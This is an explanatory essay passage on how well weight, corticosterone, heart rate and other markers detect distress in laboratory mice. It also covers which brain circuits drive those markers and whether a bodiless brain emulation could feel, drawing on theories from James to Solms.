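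Hickman's stressed mice lived alone and the others lived in threes, so some of the difference may be due to isolation. The neutrophil and lymphocyte counts also stayed within the normal range for the strain, so a vet who tested one of the stressed mice without a comparison group would probably have noticed nothing abnormal.

The neutrophil-lymphocyte ratio seems to reflect longer-lasting stress than corticosterone does. In *Evaluation of the neutrophil-lymphocyte ratio as a measure of distress in rats* (2014), brief stress raised corticosterone but not the ratio, and chronic stress raised the ratio but not corticosterone. A laboratory that measured only corticosterone could therefore miss long-term distress.

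Other rat experiments gave less consistent results. *Effects of psychogenic stress on some peripheral and central inflammatory markers* reports that 24 hours after a long period of stress, the ratio had fallen in one strain and risen in another, though the second strain did not differ significantly from its unstressed controls. Infection also changes the ratio. Researchers still rely on it, however. *Welfare Assessment of Female BALB/c Mice Housed with Different Environmental Enrichment Materials*, from July 2026, describes the ratio as a validated marker of stress and uses it to compare ways of furnishing a cage.

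### How to measure a marker's accuracy

Averages can show that a marker responds to surgery, but not how often it correctly classifies a single mouse. To find that out, researchers choose a cut-off, such as 5 percent weight loss, and count the animals on either side of it.

Sensitivity is the proportion of distressed animals that the cut-off classes as distressed, and specificity is the proportion of undistressed animals that it classes as undistressed. Accuracy is the proportion of all animals that it classes correctly. If a laboratory lowers its cut-off from 5 percent weight loss to 2 percent, it will detect more distressed mice but also misclassify more undistressed ones, so sensitivity will rise and specificity will fall.

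The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a marker separates the two groups across all possible cut-offs. Researchers plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate at each cut-off and measure the area under the resulting curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen distressed animal has a worse reading than a randomly chosen undistressed one, with ties counting as half. A perfect marker has an AUC of 1, and a marker no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5.

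### Ten sets of mice

Leitner and colleagues applied these measures to their ten datasets. In two, the mice had transmitters implanted, as described earlier. In three, surgeons tied off the bile duct, which causes lasting illness. In the other five, repeated cerulein injections over several weeks caused chronic pancreatitis, which the researchers consider fairly mild.

They tested body weight, a distress score, burrowing and nest quality. An observer gives the distress score based on appearance, behaviour, weight loss and signs specific to the procedure. They measured burrowing by how much food a mouse dug out of a tube. They did not test heart rate, corticosterone, temperature or immune cells, so weight is the only bodily marker they give accuracy figures for.

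Weight perfectly distinguished mice on the day of implantation from the same mice before surgery, with an AUC of 1. The researchers took that day's weight the next morning to capture the effect. After bile duct surgery, both weight and the distress score had AUCs of at least 0.89. In chronic pancreatitis, the AUC for weight fell as low as 0.62, with the weakest results in females, and the AUC for the distress score fell to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

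To use a marker, a laboratory needs a cut-off that also works on new mice. Leitner and colleagues took the best cut-off from one dataset for each procedure and applied it to all the datasets for that procedure. The table shows how often each cut-off was correct. "Marked distress" covers the day of implantation and all stages after bile duct surgery, and "mild distress" covers pancreatitis and the period from about one week after implantation.

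| Measure | Accuracy under marked distress | Accuracy under mild distress |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 86–100% | 56–95% |
| Distress score | 96–100% | 50–97% |
| Burrowing | 65–100% | 39–88% |
| Nest quality | 68–96% | 19–60% |

Because the researchers compared mice before and after each procedure, the two groups were usually about the same size, so guessing would be right about half the time and an accuracy of 56 percent is barely better. In pancreatitis, the weight cut-off identified as few as 31 percent of the mice the researchers counted as distressed. The 19 percent accuracy for nests is far worse than chance, probably because nest quality before any procedure varied widely between projects, so a cut-off from one project did not suit another.

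These ranges include the dataset used to set each cut-off, where a good result is easier to get. All ten datasets come from one institute in Rostock, which also produced the studies by Kumstel and Xie. Accuracy could be lower in a laboratory with different mice, food and staff.

A more basic problem is that nobody knew which mice were in distress. Leitner and colleagues counted every mouse as undistressed before the procedure and distressed at every stage after it. Their figures therefore show how well a measure detects that a mouse has had a procedure. That is probably close to detecting distress after a severe operation, but it may not be two weeks after a transmitter implantation, because earlier work they cite found that heart rate, movement and faecal corticosterone recover within a few days.

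In those later weeks, every mouse had a distress score of zero, but weight still distinguished most of them from their condition before surgery. Weight may have revealed distress that the observers missed, or the mice may have felt fine but not yet regained the weight they had lost. We can't tell which from the data, so other measures may have performed poorly under mild distress partly because some mice really had recovered.

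A mouse with a blocked bile duct or a damaged pancreas might also lose weight even if it ate normally and felt no pain, because bile helps the body absorb fat and the pancreas makes digestive enzymes. All the mice had the painkiller metamizole in their drinking water, so the results come only from treated animals.

The distress score includes weight loss, so it isn't an independent check on weight. If both measures suggest that a mouse is distressed, they may reflect the same weight loss. Most other pairs of measures were weakly correlated, perhaps partly because the researchers took them at different times, from 30 minutes after the procedure to the next day.

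### What an alarm means for one mouse

Even a fairly accurate marker can produce mostly false alarms if distress is rare. Suppose 10 of a laboratory's 100 mice are in distress, and the laboratory uses a weight cut-off with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, the lowest figures that Leitner and colleagues report for weight one to two weeks after implantation. The cut-off would flag about 8 of the distressed mice and about 9 of the other 90, so just over half of the alarms would be false.

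The cut-off correctly raises an alarm for 8 of the 10 distressed mice and misses 2. It also raises an alarm for 9 of the 90 others. So there are 17 alarms, and only 8 of them are true:

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 47 percent

The accuracy here is 89 percent, slightly lower than the 90 percent a technician would achieve by declaring every mouse healthy without looking. If 50 of the 100 mice were in distress, perhaps because they had just had surgery, the same cut-off would produce 45 alarms, 40 of them true.

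The strength of an alarm as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of distress by 8, raising them from 1:9 to 8:9. A second alarm from an equally good, independent marker would raise the odds to 64:9, a probability of about 88 percent.

A weak marker changes the odds much less. The lowest accuracy for weight under mild distress was 56 percent. A sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 62 percent, for example, would give that accuracy in equal groups. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.3, and an alarm would raise the probability of distress from 10 percent to only 13 percent.

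### Vital signs in patients who cannot speak

Intensive-care staff face a similar problem with patients who can't speak because of sedation or a breathing tube. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's 2018 guidelines advise against treating heart rate, blood pressure or breathing rate as valid indicators of pain in these patients. A change in vital signs should only prompt staff to check for pain by asking the patient, if possible, or by using a scale that scores facial expression, movement and muscle tension.

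Heart rate can still be a useful marker in mice. Arras and colleagues used healthy mice, several days of baseline recordings and a quiet room, and they recommend heart rate as a marker only under such conditions. Intensive-care patients often have infections, blood loss or drugs that affect the heart. The human guidance shows that heart rate indicates little about pain without controlled conditions, even in people, who can usually describe their pain.

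### What an emulation would lose with each marker

Weight would be the most serious marker to lose for detecting severe distress. It performed well in both kinds of surgery that Leitner and colleagues studied, and any laboratory can measure it. Losing food intake as a marker too would remove little further information, because the mice in Arras's experiment probably lost weight mainly by eating less. Weight would matter much less for detecting mild distress, since a reading may barely change the odds that an animal is distressed.

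Without corticosterone, researchers would lose a rough measure of how strongly a recent event had affected an animal. Even in living rodents, corticosterone doesn't distinguish pain from excitement or rough handling. Faecal measurements are better suited to long illnesses, but the evidence from Xie's mice supports them only for large tumours.

Heart rate is harder to judge. In Arras's experiment, it revealed a response to surgery in mice that looked well and tracked that response over hours, which weight can't do. But the evidence comes from small groups, Goecke and colleagues did not find the effect, and neither team calculated how often heart rate correctly shows whether an individual mouse is in pain. A brain emulation without a body may recover some of this information if it includes the brain cells that control the heart. Losing heart rate variability would matter less until researchers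 agree on whether a rise or a fall indicates pain.

Losing temperature readings would remove almost no evidence of pain after surgery, though it would remove a useful check for infection. The neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio is somewhat useful as a sign of long-term stress in groups of animals, but of very little use for a single animal without a comparison group.

Losing these markers could still matter more in an emulation than in a mouse. When a mouse loses weight after an operation, staff already know that it has a wound, and they can look at its posture and nest. A brain-only emulation would have no wound, posture or nest, and staff might not know which of its inputs were harmful. Even a marker with a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 would be useful if there were little other evidence.

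## Recordings from the brain cells that drive the markers

A brain emulation without a heart or adrenal glands may still include the neurons that control them. Neuroscientists have recorded from, stimulated and silenced many such neurons in living rats and mice. Recordings show when the neurons send a command signal, and silencing them shows whether the marker depends on that signal. An observer would need to know both before using the signal in place of a pulse or a blood sample.

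Many of the recordings come from fibre photometry. Experimenters use a virus to make one type of neuron produce a protein that glows more brightly when the cell is active, and an optical fibre implanted in the brain collects the light. They can also make neurons produce proteins that let light or a drug switch the cells on or off.

### The cells that start the stress axis

CRH neurons in the hypothalamus start the stress axis by secreting corticotropin-releasing hormone. Kim, Han and Iremonger (2019), in *Stress experience and hormone feedback tune distinct components of hypothalamic CRH neuron activity*, recorded from these neurons in 64 male mice while playing loud white noise for five minutes. Activity peaked about five seconds after the noise began, well before a blood sample could have shown a response, and stayed raised while the noise lasted. It then took nearly four minutes on average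 to return to its resting level, although in some mice it dropped almost at once. In eight mice, corticosterone rose from about 34 nanograms per millilitre of blood before the noise to 148 half an hour after it.

Stimulating CRH neurons is enough to raise corticosterone. In *Hypothalamic PVN CRH Neurons Signal Through PVN GABA Neurons to Suppress GnRH*, experimenters used light to activate these neurons in small groups of mice without ovaries. Corticosterone had risen after 30 minutes, or after 15 in mice given replacement oestrogen. An observer would therefore have to make assumptions about oestrogen, which an emulation also lacks, to convert the activity of its CRH neurons into a corticosterone level.

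The CRH neurons receive input from the dorsomedial hypothalamus, a nearby region that also influences the sympathetic nerves. *Cortical–Hypothalamic Integration of Autonomic and Endocrine Stress Responses* reviews rat experiments in which drugs that inhibit this region weakened the rises in ACTH, heart rate and blood pressure under stress. *Hypothalamic CRH neurons orchestrate complex behaviours after stress* (2016) reports that mice spent less time grooming when experimenters used light to silence the CRH neurons for 15 minutes after electric shocks to the feet. Activity in these cells may therefore do more than trigger hormone release.

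White noise is stressful but doesn't injure anything. In *State-dependent activity dynamics of hypothalamic stress effector neurons*, Ichiyama, Mestern and colleagues (2022) used a stimulus closer to a wound, sending electric pulses into the sciatic nerve of the hind leg in anaesthetised mice. The average firing rate of 13 CRH neurons, recorded individually with electrodes, rose from 3.1 to 4.9 spikes per second. The anaesthetised mice presumably felt nothing, so the firing of these neurons can reflect nociception without pain.

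The firing pattern also changed. At rest, many of the neurons fired short bursts of two to six spikes, separated by about two seconds of near silence. Nerve stimulation made the bursts about two-thirds rarer and single spikes much more frequent, so an observer who took bursts as a sign of alarm would misread the recordings.

Ichiyama and colleagues used a computer model to explain the bursts, and the results suggested that they depend on inhibitory neurons that the CRH neurons excite. CRH neurons in a brain slice, which has lost most of its normal inputs, do not burst in response to a simple electric current, but they did when the team injected the more complex currents that the model predicted. *Hypothalamic recurrent inhibition regulates functional states of stress effector neurons*, a 2025 preprint, describes two similar states in awake, freely moving mice: synchronised low activity at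 rest and reversible high activity under mild stress. Leighton, in *New research shows how the brain shifts into 'stress mode'*, compares the local inhibitory circuit to a brake. An emulation that modelled CRH neurons accurately but the inhibitory neurons around them inaccurately might show signs of stress when nothing had happened to it.

### Brainstem neurons that drive the heart

Many sympathetic signals to the heart and blood vessels pass through C1 neurons in the lower brainstem, some of which send fibres to the part of the spinal cord where the sympathetic nerves begin. *Control of Blood Pressure Variability Across Behavioral States by Brainstem Adrenergic Neurons* (2026) used photometry to record C1 neurons in freely moving rats. The neurons quickly became active when a rat woke from non-REM sleep, stayed active throughout REM sleep, and became even more active when the rat moved.

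*Emergent Roles of RVLMC1 Neurons in Cardiovascular Homeostasis and Systemic Physiological Regulation* (Souza, Faborode and Omoto, 2026) reports that C1 neurons' response to waking changed little when experimenters cut the nerves from the pressure sensors in the arteries, but that the cut almost eliminated their response to a fall in blood pressure. The response to waking therefore seems to originate in the brain, and a brain-only emulation might reproduce it. The emulation would probably lose the response to falling blood pressure.

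Results differ on how much a resting animal's blood pressure depends on these cells. *Role of ventral medullary catecholaminergic neurons for respiratory modulation of sympathetic outflow* reports that silencing the C1 region in 12 awake rats lowered heart rate from about 375 to 306 beats per minute and average blood pressure from 85 to 57 millimetres of mercury. But Souza and colleagues report that silencing C1 neurons with light in resting animals lowers blood pressure only slightly. Permanently destroying the neurons left average pressure unchanged, although pressure became less stable when the rats woke or moved.

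The methods may have silenced different sets of cells, and other neurons may compensate after permanent damage. An observer could not use any of these results to calculate a pulse from C1 neurons alone, because the heart has its own pacemaker and the vagus nerve slows it. Heart rate variability would be even harder to estimate because it depends on the timing of every beat.

Some evidence suggests that lasting pain affects this brainstem region. In *Enhancement in Tonically Active Glutamatergic Inputs to the Rostral Ventrolateral Medulla Contributes* (2017), Wang, Zou and colleagues tightened a tie around a facial nerve in rats, a standard way to produce nerve pain. The rats developed higher blood pressure and more activity in the sympathetic nerves to the kidneys, which the team attributes partly to stronger excitatory input to the region that contains the C1 neurons. This experiment is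 more relevant to an injured mouse than the recordings during sleep and movement, but it concerns blood pressure more than heart rate.

Some of the body's response to injury bypasses the brain. *Sympathetic Responses to Noxious Stimulation of Muscle and Skin* reports that in cats whose spinal cords were disconnected from the brain, harmful stimulation of the skin still excited most of the sympathetic neurons that narrow blood vessels in muscle. An observer who watched only the brain would miss this reflex. In anaesthetised cats, the same kind of stimulation inhibited most of the sympathetic neurons that supply the skin, so there is no single level of sympathetic activity to look for.

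### From prefrontal cortex to body heat

Social stress can raise a rat's core temperature by up to 2°C within 30 minutes, according to *The histaminergic system is involved in psychological stress‐induced hyperthermia in rats*. In *Where mind meets body*, Kataoka and Nakamura (2020) describe how their team traced this response to the cortex. They exposed rats to attacks by a dominant rat and looked for active neurons connected to the dorsomedial hypothalamus. They found a group deep in the medial prefrontal cortex, in two adjoining areas called the dorsal peduncular cortex and the dorsal tenia tecta.

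These neurons receive signals from several brain regions involved in emotion and excite cells in the dorsomedial hypothalamus. The signal to produce heat then passes through the raphe pallidus, a relay in the brainstem, and along sympathetic nerves to brown fat, which burns energy to warm the body. When the team used light to stimulate the path from the cortex, brown fat produced more heat, and heart rate and blood pressure rose, much as they do under stress.

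Silencing the path had the opposite effect. Nagoya University's *Researchers discover psychosomatic mechanism in the brain* reports that inhibiting the path with light for ten minutes suppressed the rise in heart rate in stressed rats, and that destroying the neurons suppressed the rises in brown-fat and core temperature. The university says the stress responses were eliminated, but Kataoka and Nakamura say inhibition "mostly abolished" them. The rats could still regulate their temperature normally when they were not under stress. Activity in this path is therefore a more specific sign of stress than activity in C1 neurons, which help control blood pressure in everyday life.

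The next region along the path, the dorsomedial hypothalamus, also seems to be necessary. *Hypothalamic Regulation of Brown Adipose Tissue Thermogenesis and Energy Homeostasis* describes an experiment in which a drug that shuts down neurons there prevented stress from raising brown fat and body temperature. The two sides of the region differ in their effect on heart rate. In *Excitatory Amino Acid Receptors Mediate Asymmetry and Lateralization in the Descending Cardiovascular*, stress raised the heart rate of awake rats by 132 beats per minute after dummy injections. Blocking excitatory receptors on the right side reduced the rise to 12, but blocking them on the left reduced it only to 87. Averaging the two sides in an emulation could therefore weaken the most useful part of the signal.

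Silencing the path from the cortex also changed the rats' behavior. A defeated rat normally avoids its attacker, but rats with the path silenced approached their attacker and interacted with it. The path may drive avoidance and the bodily response separately, or silencing it may have made the rats less afraid. If silencing the path reduced fear, its activity would be closer to an affective state than activity in C1 neurons is. But the stressor was a hostile rat, so these experiments don't show that the path responds to a surgical wound.

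### Parabrachial cells and appetite

The alarm cells in the parabrachial complex produce a signalling molecule called calcitonin gene-related peptide (CGRP). *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* (2025) notes that stimulating these neurons strongly inhibits feeding and that animals find the stimulation unpleasant. The neurons are therefore obvious candidates for the cause of appetite loss after an injury.

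However, CGRP neurons respond to much more than pain. *Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses* (2021) lists electric shocks, pinches and painful heat among their triggers, along with a chemical that causes nausea, a bacterial toxin, tumours and the hormones that signal fullness. Photometry in *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* (2025) showed that the cells also respond to an expanding shadow, which resembles an approaching predator, and to a tone the animals had learned to fear, but not to neutral stimuli. In *Parabrachial CGRP neurons modulate active defensive behavior under a naturalistic threat*, Pyeon, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that the cells influence how animals defend themselves against a predator-like robot.

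Silencing CGRP neurons has had mixed results. *Dissociable control of unconditioned responses and associative fear learning by parabrachial CGRP neurons* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that mice with inactivated CGRP neurons react less to bodily pain and form weaker fear memories. Earlier work cited in the 2025 feeding paper found that silencing the neurons made meals last longer, which suggested that they help produce normal fullness. The 2025 experiments found that eating activates the neurons but that they control learning, not fullness. High activity in an emulation's CGRP neurons could therefore mean that it was in pain or felt sick, or that someone had stimulated the inputs that signal a large meal.

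A different group of parabrachial cells may be a better guide to loss of appetite from pain. *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* (Phua, Tan and colleagues, 2021) examined cells that send fibres to the lateral hypothalamus, a region that promotes eating. These cells respond to nociception and are distinct from the danger-signalling cells that connect to the amygdala. When the team activated them, mice ate less often and worked less for a food reward. The cells can therefore suppress eating, but stimulation alone can't show how much of an injured mouse's loss of appetite they cause.

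### Reading command signals in an emulation

Emulations would make these neurons much easier to study, because an observer could inspect each CRH or C1 neuron without surgery, a virus or an optical fibre, and without touching the animal. When Kim and colleagues injected living mice during a recording, the handling and the needle produced a visible response in the CRH neurons.

An emulation would also let experimenters repeat a test exactly, without earlier runs affecting later ones. When Kim's team played the same noise to mice again after 30 minutes, the average response of the CRH neurons was 65 percent as large as the first, and after two hours it was 46 percent. The mice might have minded the noise less, or they might only have recognised it. Experimenters could save an emulation's state before the first noise and restart from there as often as they liked.

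An emulation's lack of adrenal glands might not disrupt these short responses. Kim's team gave some mice a drug that stops the body making corticosterone, and their CRH neurons still responded normally to the first noise and less to the second. Only the activity between noises changed, staying higher than in untreated mice.

A harder problem is that the cells also become active for ordinary reasons unrelated to pain. *A hypothalamic circuit for circadian regulation of corticosterone secretion* (2026) traces the daily rise in corticosterone in male mice to a chain of cells that runs from the brain's daily clock through the dorsomedial hypothalamus to the CRH neurons. CRH neurons also receive input from cells that regulate appetite, and in *Deciphering molecular inputs to CRH neurons from POMC neurons* (2025), activating those cells raised stress hormones. Exertion affects sympathetic activity,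 and *Spinal projecting neurons in rostral ventromedial medulla co-regulate motor and sympathetic tone* (2024) identifies brainstem neurons that adjust it together with muscle tone. According to *Hypothalamic Regulation of Cardiorespiratory Functions* (2024), the dorsomedial hypothalamus also takes part in ordinary control of the heart and breathing.

These are largely the same ambiguities that affect the organs. If corticosterone levels can't be used to tell pain from excitement, a count of spikes in CRH neurons probably can't either.

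Besides counting spikes, an observer of an emulation could trace which inputs made the command neurons fire, whereas a fast pulse looks much the same whether fear or exercise caused it. The observer could then remove the daily clock's input, run the same hour again, and see whether the CRH neurons were still active. If they were, the clock could not be the whole explanation. Blood tests don't allow this kind of experiment, which is probably the strongest reason to expect command signals to be more informative than the markers they replace.

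Several command signals together would be weaker evidence of distress than they appear. The dorsomedial hypothalamus influences heart rate, body heat and the stress axis, so one burst of activity there could trigger command signals for all three. Multiplying the likelihood ratios as if the signals were independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

Researchers also need to test how pain relief affects these signals. The noise in Kim's experiment was not painful, and Ichiyama and colleagues did not test whether a painkiller prevented the CRH response to nerve stimulation. A more useful experiment would repeat the rat operation in which the local anaesthetic ropivacaine prevented the rise in heart rate, while recording from CRH and C1 neurons. If the anaesthetic also prevented a change in those neurons, there would be better evidence linking that change to the wound. The researchers could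 then choose a cut-off and measure how often it correctly classified individual rats. The cut-off would apply to an emulation only if its neurons fired at realistic rates.

### What a model of the cortex would show

A cortex-only emulation lacks most of these command cells, but it might include the start of the path from the prefrontal cortex to the hypothalamus. Scientia's *Mapping the Mind's Command Centre for the Body* describes a project that found direct connections from the dorsal peduncular cortex and a neighbouring area to brain regions that control hormone release and heart rate. In a detailed enough model of the whole mouse cortex, an observer could look for activity in the dorsal peduncular cortex, but not for the hypothalamic response that normally follows. The model would also lack inputs from emotion-related regions outside the cortex, so the activity might not occur when it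 should.

Someone searching such a model by cell type name could pick the wrong neurons. In *CRH neurons in the AM-ACC circuit drive chronic pain and anxiety comorbidity*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied neurons that produce CRH in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area involved in the unpleasantness of pain. Mice injected with an irritant in the hind paws became more sensitive to touch and more anxious, and the experiments linked both changes to these neurons and their input from the thalamus. The neurons produce the same molecule as CRH neurons in the hypothalamus but do not start the stress axis, so their activity could not be converted into a corticosterone level. It might still be worth monitoring as a sign of pain itself.

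### Weight and inflammation

No group of neurons commands a mouse to weigh less. Its weight depends on how much energy it absorbs and spends over days:

change in stored energy = (absorbed on day 1 − spent on day 1) + (absorbed on day 2 − spent on day 2) + …

Suppose a 25-gram mouse spends 50 kilojoules a day and absorbs 45. After four days it has lost 20 kilojoules, the energy in about half a gram of fat, which is 2 percent of its weight. To detect this loss from brain activity, an observer would have to estimate both eating and energy use to within a few percent every day, because a 10 percent error in either would be about as large as the daily shortfall.

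Even perfect knowledge of the feeding circuits would not be enough to predict a mouse's weight, because illness can change how much of its food the mouse absorbs. The brain signals that control energy use are also hard to interpret. Souza and colleagues describe experiments in which stimulating C1 neurons and closely related cells lowered body temperature and metabolic rate in some mice, and others in which similar stimulation woke rats and raised their blood pressure. They suggest that the experimenters may have stimulated different groups of cells. An observer could track the activity of appetite-suppressing neurons in an emulation for days, but this would be a new marker, whose accuracy would have to be tested separately from that of weight.

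Inflammation after surgery starts in the injured tissue, which a brain-only emulation lacks. The brain can influence this inflammation, and Souza's review describes experiments in which stimulating C1 neurons in mice before an injury protected their kidneys and lungs. After seven days of repeated stimulation, the protection of the lungs was much weaker because the adrenal glands no longer responded as strongly. The stimulation had stayed the same, so someone observing only the C1 neurons could not have known that the adrenal response had weakened.

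Interleukin-6 from a wound can raise corticosterone without the brain's involvement. An estimate of corticosterone based on CRH neurons alone could therefore also be too low for a mouse that has had surgery, even if the observer recorded every neuron correctly.

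## Theories of whether feeling depends on the body

An observer who could read every command neuron in an emulation would know what its brain was signaling the missing organs to do. This would not settle whether the emulation could feel anything without signals coming back from those organs. Psychologists have argued since 1884 about whether feeling depends on such signals.

### Emotion as the feeling of bodily change

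In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), the American psychologist William James argued that people feel afraid because they tremble, rather than the reverse, as most people assume. The sight of a bear, for example, directly changes the heart, breathing, muscles and glands, and "our feeling of the same changes as they occur IS the emotion". Without these changes, James thought, a person might judge it best to run but would not feel afraid.

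In his main argument, James asks the reader to imagine a strong fear and then take away the racing heart, shallow breathing, trembling lips and gooseflesh. He thought that only a cold, neutral perception would remain. This is weak evidence because it relies on introspection and, as he admits, some people who tried the exercise disagreed.

In a footnote, James asks how we feel a bodily change. Nerves might carry a signal back to the brain after the organ has responded, or we might be conscious of the brain's command as it goes out to the organ. He believed the evidence favoured the returning signal. If he was wrong, a brain-only emulation could keep its emotions, since it still sends the commands.

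James also wrote that a person with no bodily sensation who still had strong emotions would disprove his theory. The closest case he found was a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who had lost all sensation except in one eye and one ear. The boy showed grief, shame, anger and fear, and his doctor thought the case counted somewhat against the theory. James replied that nobody had asked the boy whether he felt these emotions or only behaved as if he did. People with spinal injuries or autonomic failure provide a less complete test, but they can report whether they feel emotions.

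### Objections from physiology

In *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon (1927) argued that animal surgery had shown that emotion doesn't need the internal organs. Charles Sherrington had cut the spinal cord and vagus nerves in dogs, so that no nerve signals from the heart, lungs or gut could reach the brain. One dog seemed as angry, joyful and fearful as ever. Cannon's own team removed the entire sympathetic nervous system from cats, which still hissed, growled and bared their teeth at a barking dog, although their hair no longer stood on end.

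Cannon concedes that nobody could tell whether these animals felt the emotions they displayed. The operations also removed less of the body's input to the brain than a brain-only emulation would, because hormones could still reach the animals' brains through the blood and the cats kept their vagus nerves.

His objection about speed relies on measurements in which smooth muscle in the organs took 0.25 to 0.85 seconds to begin responding, and the stomach glands took about six minutes. Yet people often reacted emotionally to pictures within 0.8 seconds. Organ feedback therefore seems too slow to produce the first moment of many emotions. The objection is much weaker for distress that lasts for hours, because even slow hormones then have time to act on the brain.

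Cannon also argues that the bodily changes are too alike to distinguish one emotion from another. Fear, rage, fever, cold and low blood sugar all speed up the heart and release adrenaline, so if emotions were feelings of these changes, a fever should feel like rage. Defenders of James replied that differences in the muscles might distinguish the emotions. Signals from the organs might also affect how intense an emotion is without determining which emotion it is.

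Another objection was that the organs have too few sensory nerves to contribute much to feeling. Cannon cites a count of one sensory fibre for every ten outgoing ones, but in the vagus nerve most fibres run towards the brain.

The most useful human evidence in Cannon's paper comes from adrenaline injections. The Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón injected many people, who noticed palpitations, trembling and a tight throat. Some said they felt "as if afraid" but remained calm. A smaller number felt real emotion, usually sorrow, in some cases only after Marañón had talked to them about their sick children or dead parents. Cannon concludes that bodily changes don't normally produce emotion. The exceptions suggest that they can strengthen an emotion that has already begun. If so, an emulation without organs might have weaker emotions rather than none.

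Cannon proposed that emotion starts in and around the thalamus. Neurons there send commands to the muscles and organs and, at about the same time, send signals to the cortex that add feeling to plain perception. Cats without a cortex still displayed fury until surgeons removed the lower rear part of the thalamic region, which anatomists now assign to the hypothalamus. If Cannon was right, a brain-only emulation that included these regions would keep most of its emotional life.

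### A body simulated inside the brain

The neurologist Antonio Damasio agrees with James that feelings are about the body, but thinks the brain can sometimes produce them without signals from the body. Damasio and Carvalho write in *The nature of feelings* (2013) that feelings "require neural maps of body states". Usually an event changes the body, signals return to the brain, and the brain updates its map. In Damasio's "as-if body loop", brain regions involved in emotion change the map directly, so the brain can represent a racing heart while the real heart beats steadily. In Scientific American's *Feeling Our Emotions*, he gives the example of sympathy for a sick person, whose pain we partly re-create in ourselves.

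The as-if loop would answer the objection about speed, because the brain doesn't have to wait for the organs. But it also makes the theory harder to refute. If someone cut off from their body still feels fear, a supporter can attribute the fear to the loop. A better test would be to see what happens when the brain's maps of the body are damaged but the body is intact. If the theory is right, feeling should be reduced.

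*Précis of The Hidden Spring* (Solms, 2021) describes patients who kept their feelings after losing the insula on both sides. This evidence counts partly against a theory that places the maps of the body only in the cortex. It doesn't refute Damasio and Carvalho's version, because they hold that the mapping begins lower in the nervous system.

An emulation copied from an adult mouse would inherit maps that a real body had shaped, and could use them to run the as-if loop. It is less clear what an emulation could represent if modellers built it from general rules of brain development and never connected it to a body.

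### Feeling as the brain's estimate of the body

Predictive accounts start from the idea that the brain constantly guesses the causes of its sensory signals. Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, applies this to interoception. The brain combines what it expects of the body with what the nerves report, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. In the simplest case:

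estimate = (weight of expectation × expected value + weight of signal × reported value) ÷ (sum of the weights)

Suppose a mouse's brain expects a pulse of 600 beats per minute, nerve signals indicate 700, and the brain gives those signals three times as much weight as its expectation. Its estimate is (1 × 600 + 3 × 700) ÷ 4, or 675. Real neurons don't work in beats per minute, but the example shows why a missing heart could have two very different effects. If the emulated brain gives the missing signal no weight, its estimate stays at 600 and it represents a normal body. If it treats the missing signal as a reliable reading of zero, its estimate falls to (1 × 600 + 3 × 0) ÷ 4, or 150, which would be an emergency in a real mouse.

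The brain can also reduce the mismatch by changing the body, for example by raising the pulse to the level it expects. Seth thinks this is the main purpose of interoceptive prediction. Vision estimates what is out there, whereas emotion feels good or bad because it reflects how well the brain is controlling the body. An unchanging recording of a calm heartbeat might then suit a resting emulation but not a frightened one, because the recording would stay the same when the emulated brain signaled for a faster pulse.

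Seth notes that predictive theories leave open whether experiences are such estimates or are merely modelled that way. If the estimates are only part of a model, a wrong estimate of the pulse needn't feel like anything.

### Signals, survival and living tissue

People who say that feeling depends on the body may mean any of three things, each with different consequences for an emulation.

- **Signals.** Feeling needs input from a body. Software could supply this, perhaps even from a recording.
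- **Survival.** Feeling needs a body that the brain must regulate to stay alive. A recording would not do, because nothing the brain did could save or harm the recorded body.
- **Living tissue.** Feeling needs the material of a living thing. No simulation has this, however detailed its heart and glands.

James's theory, like most predictive accounts of emotion, is about signals from the body. Evidence that feeling needs these signals doesn't show that it also needs living tissue or a need to survive. For example, if pacing an animal's heart makes the animal anxious, the signals matter even though a machine set the rhythm.

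### Feeling as the regulation of needs

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, calls affect "a form of homeostasis", the process that keeps quantities such as blood oxygen within a range the animal can survive. In his account, moving further from that range feels bad and moving back toward it feels good. Someone lost in a burning building can't know the way out in advance, but they can choose a direction by whether the feeling of suffocation gets stronger or weaker as they move.

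A thermostat also corrects deviations, and Solms explains why it needn't feel anything. It has one need, whereas an animal has many that it can't add together. If an animal added fear at 5 out of 10 to sleepiness at 9 out of 10, the total of 14 out of 20 wouldn't show whether to flee or sleep. The brain must keep the needs distinct, and Solms thinks this is at least one reason they feel different. The periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region, ranks them, and the animal feels the one that currently has priority. A person running from danger may wet themselves without having felt the need to urinate. So a strong hunger signal in an emulation would not by itself show that the emulation felt hungry.

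*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) places the basic mechanism of affect in the upper brainstem. On this account, the models of mouse cortex built so far would feel nothing. An emulation with a brainstem but no body is a harder case, because Solms also counts emotional needs as homeostatic: fleeing corrects a danger signal just as breathing corrects a shortage of oxygen. In a virtual world with predators, such an emulation might feel fear, even though it could never suffocate without a body that needs oxygen.

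Solms does not think feeling requires living tissue. He writes that "in principle, an artificially conscious self-organizing system can be engineered". But it is unclear whether a simulated body would qualify. In *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, Solms and Friston (2018) base their account partly on the minimal thermodynamic conditions for being alive. When a simulated mouse runs out of simulated glucose, it dies only because a programmer wrote that rule, and the computer is unharmed. The emulation could feel if regulating simulated glucose is enough, but not if the physical system has to keep itself going.

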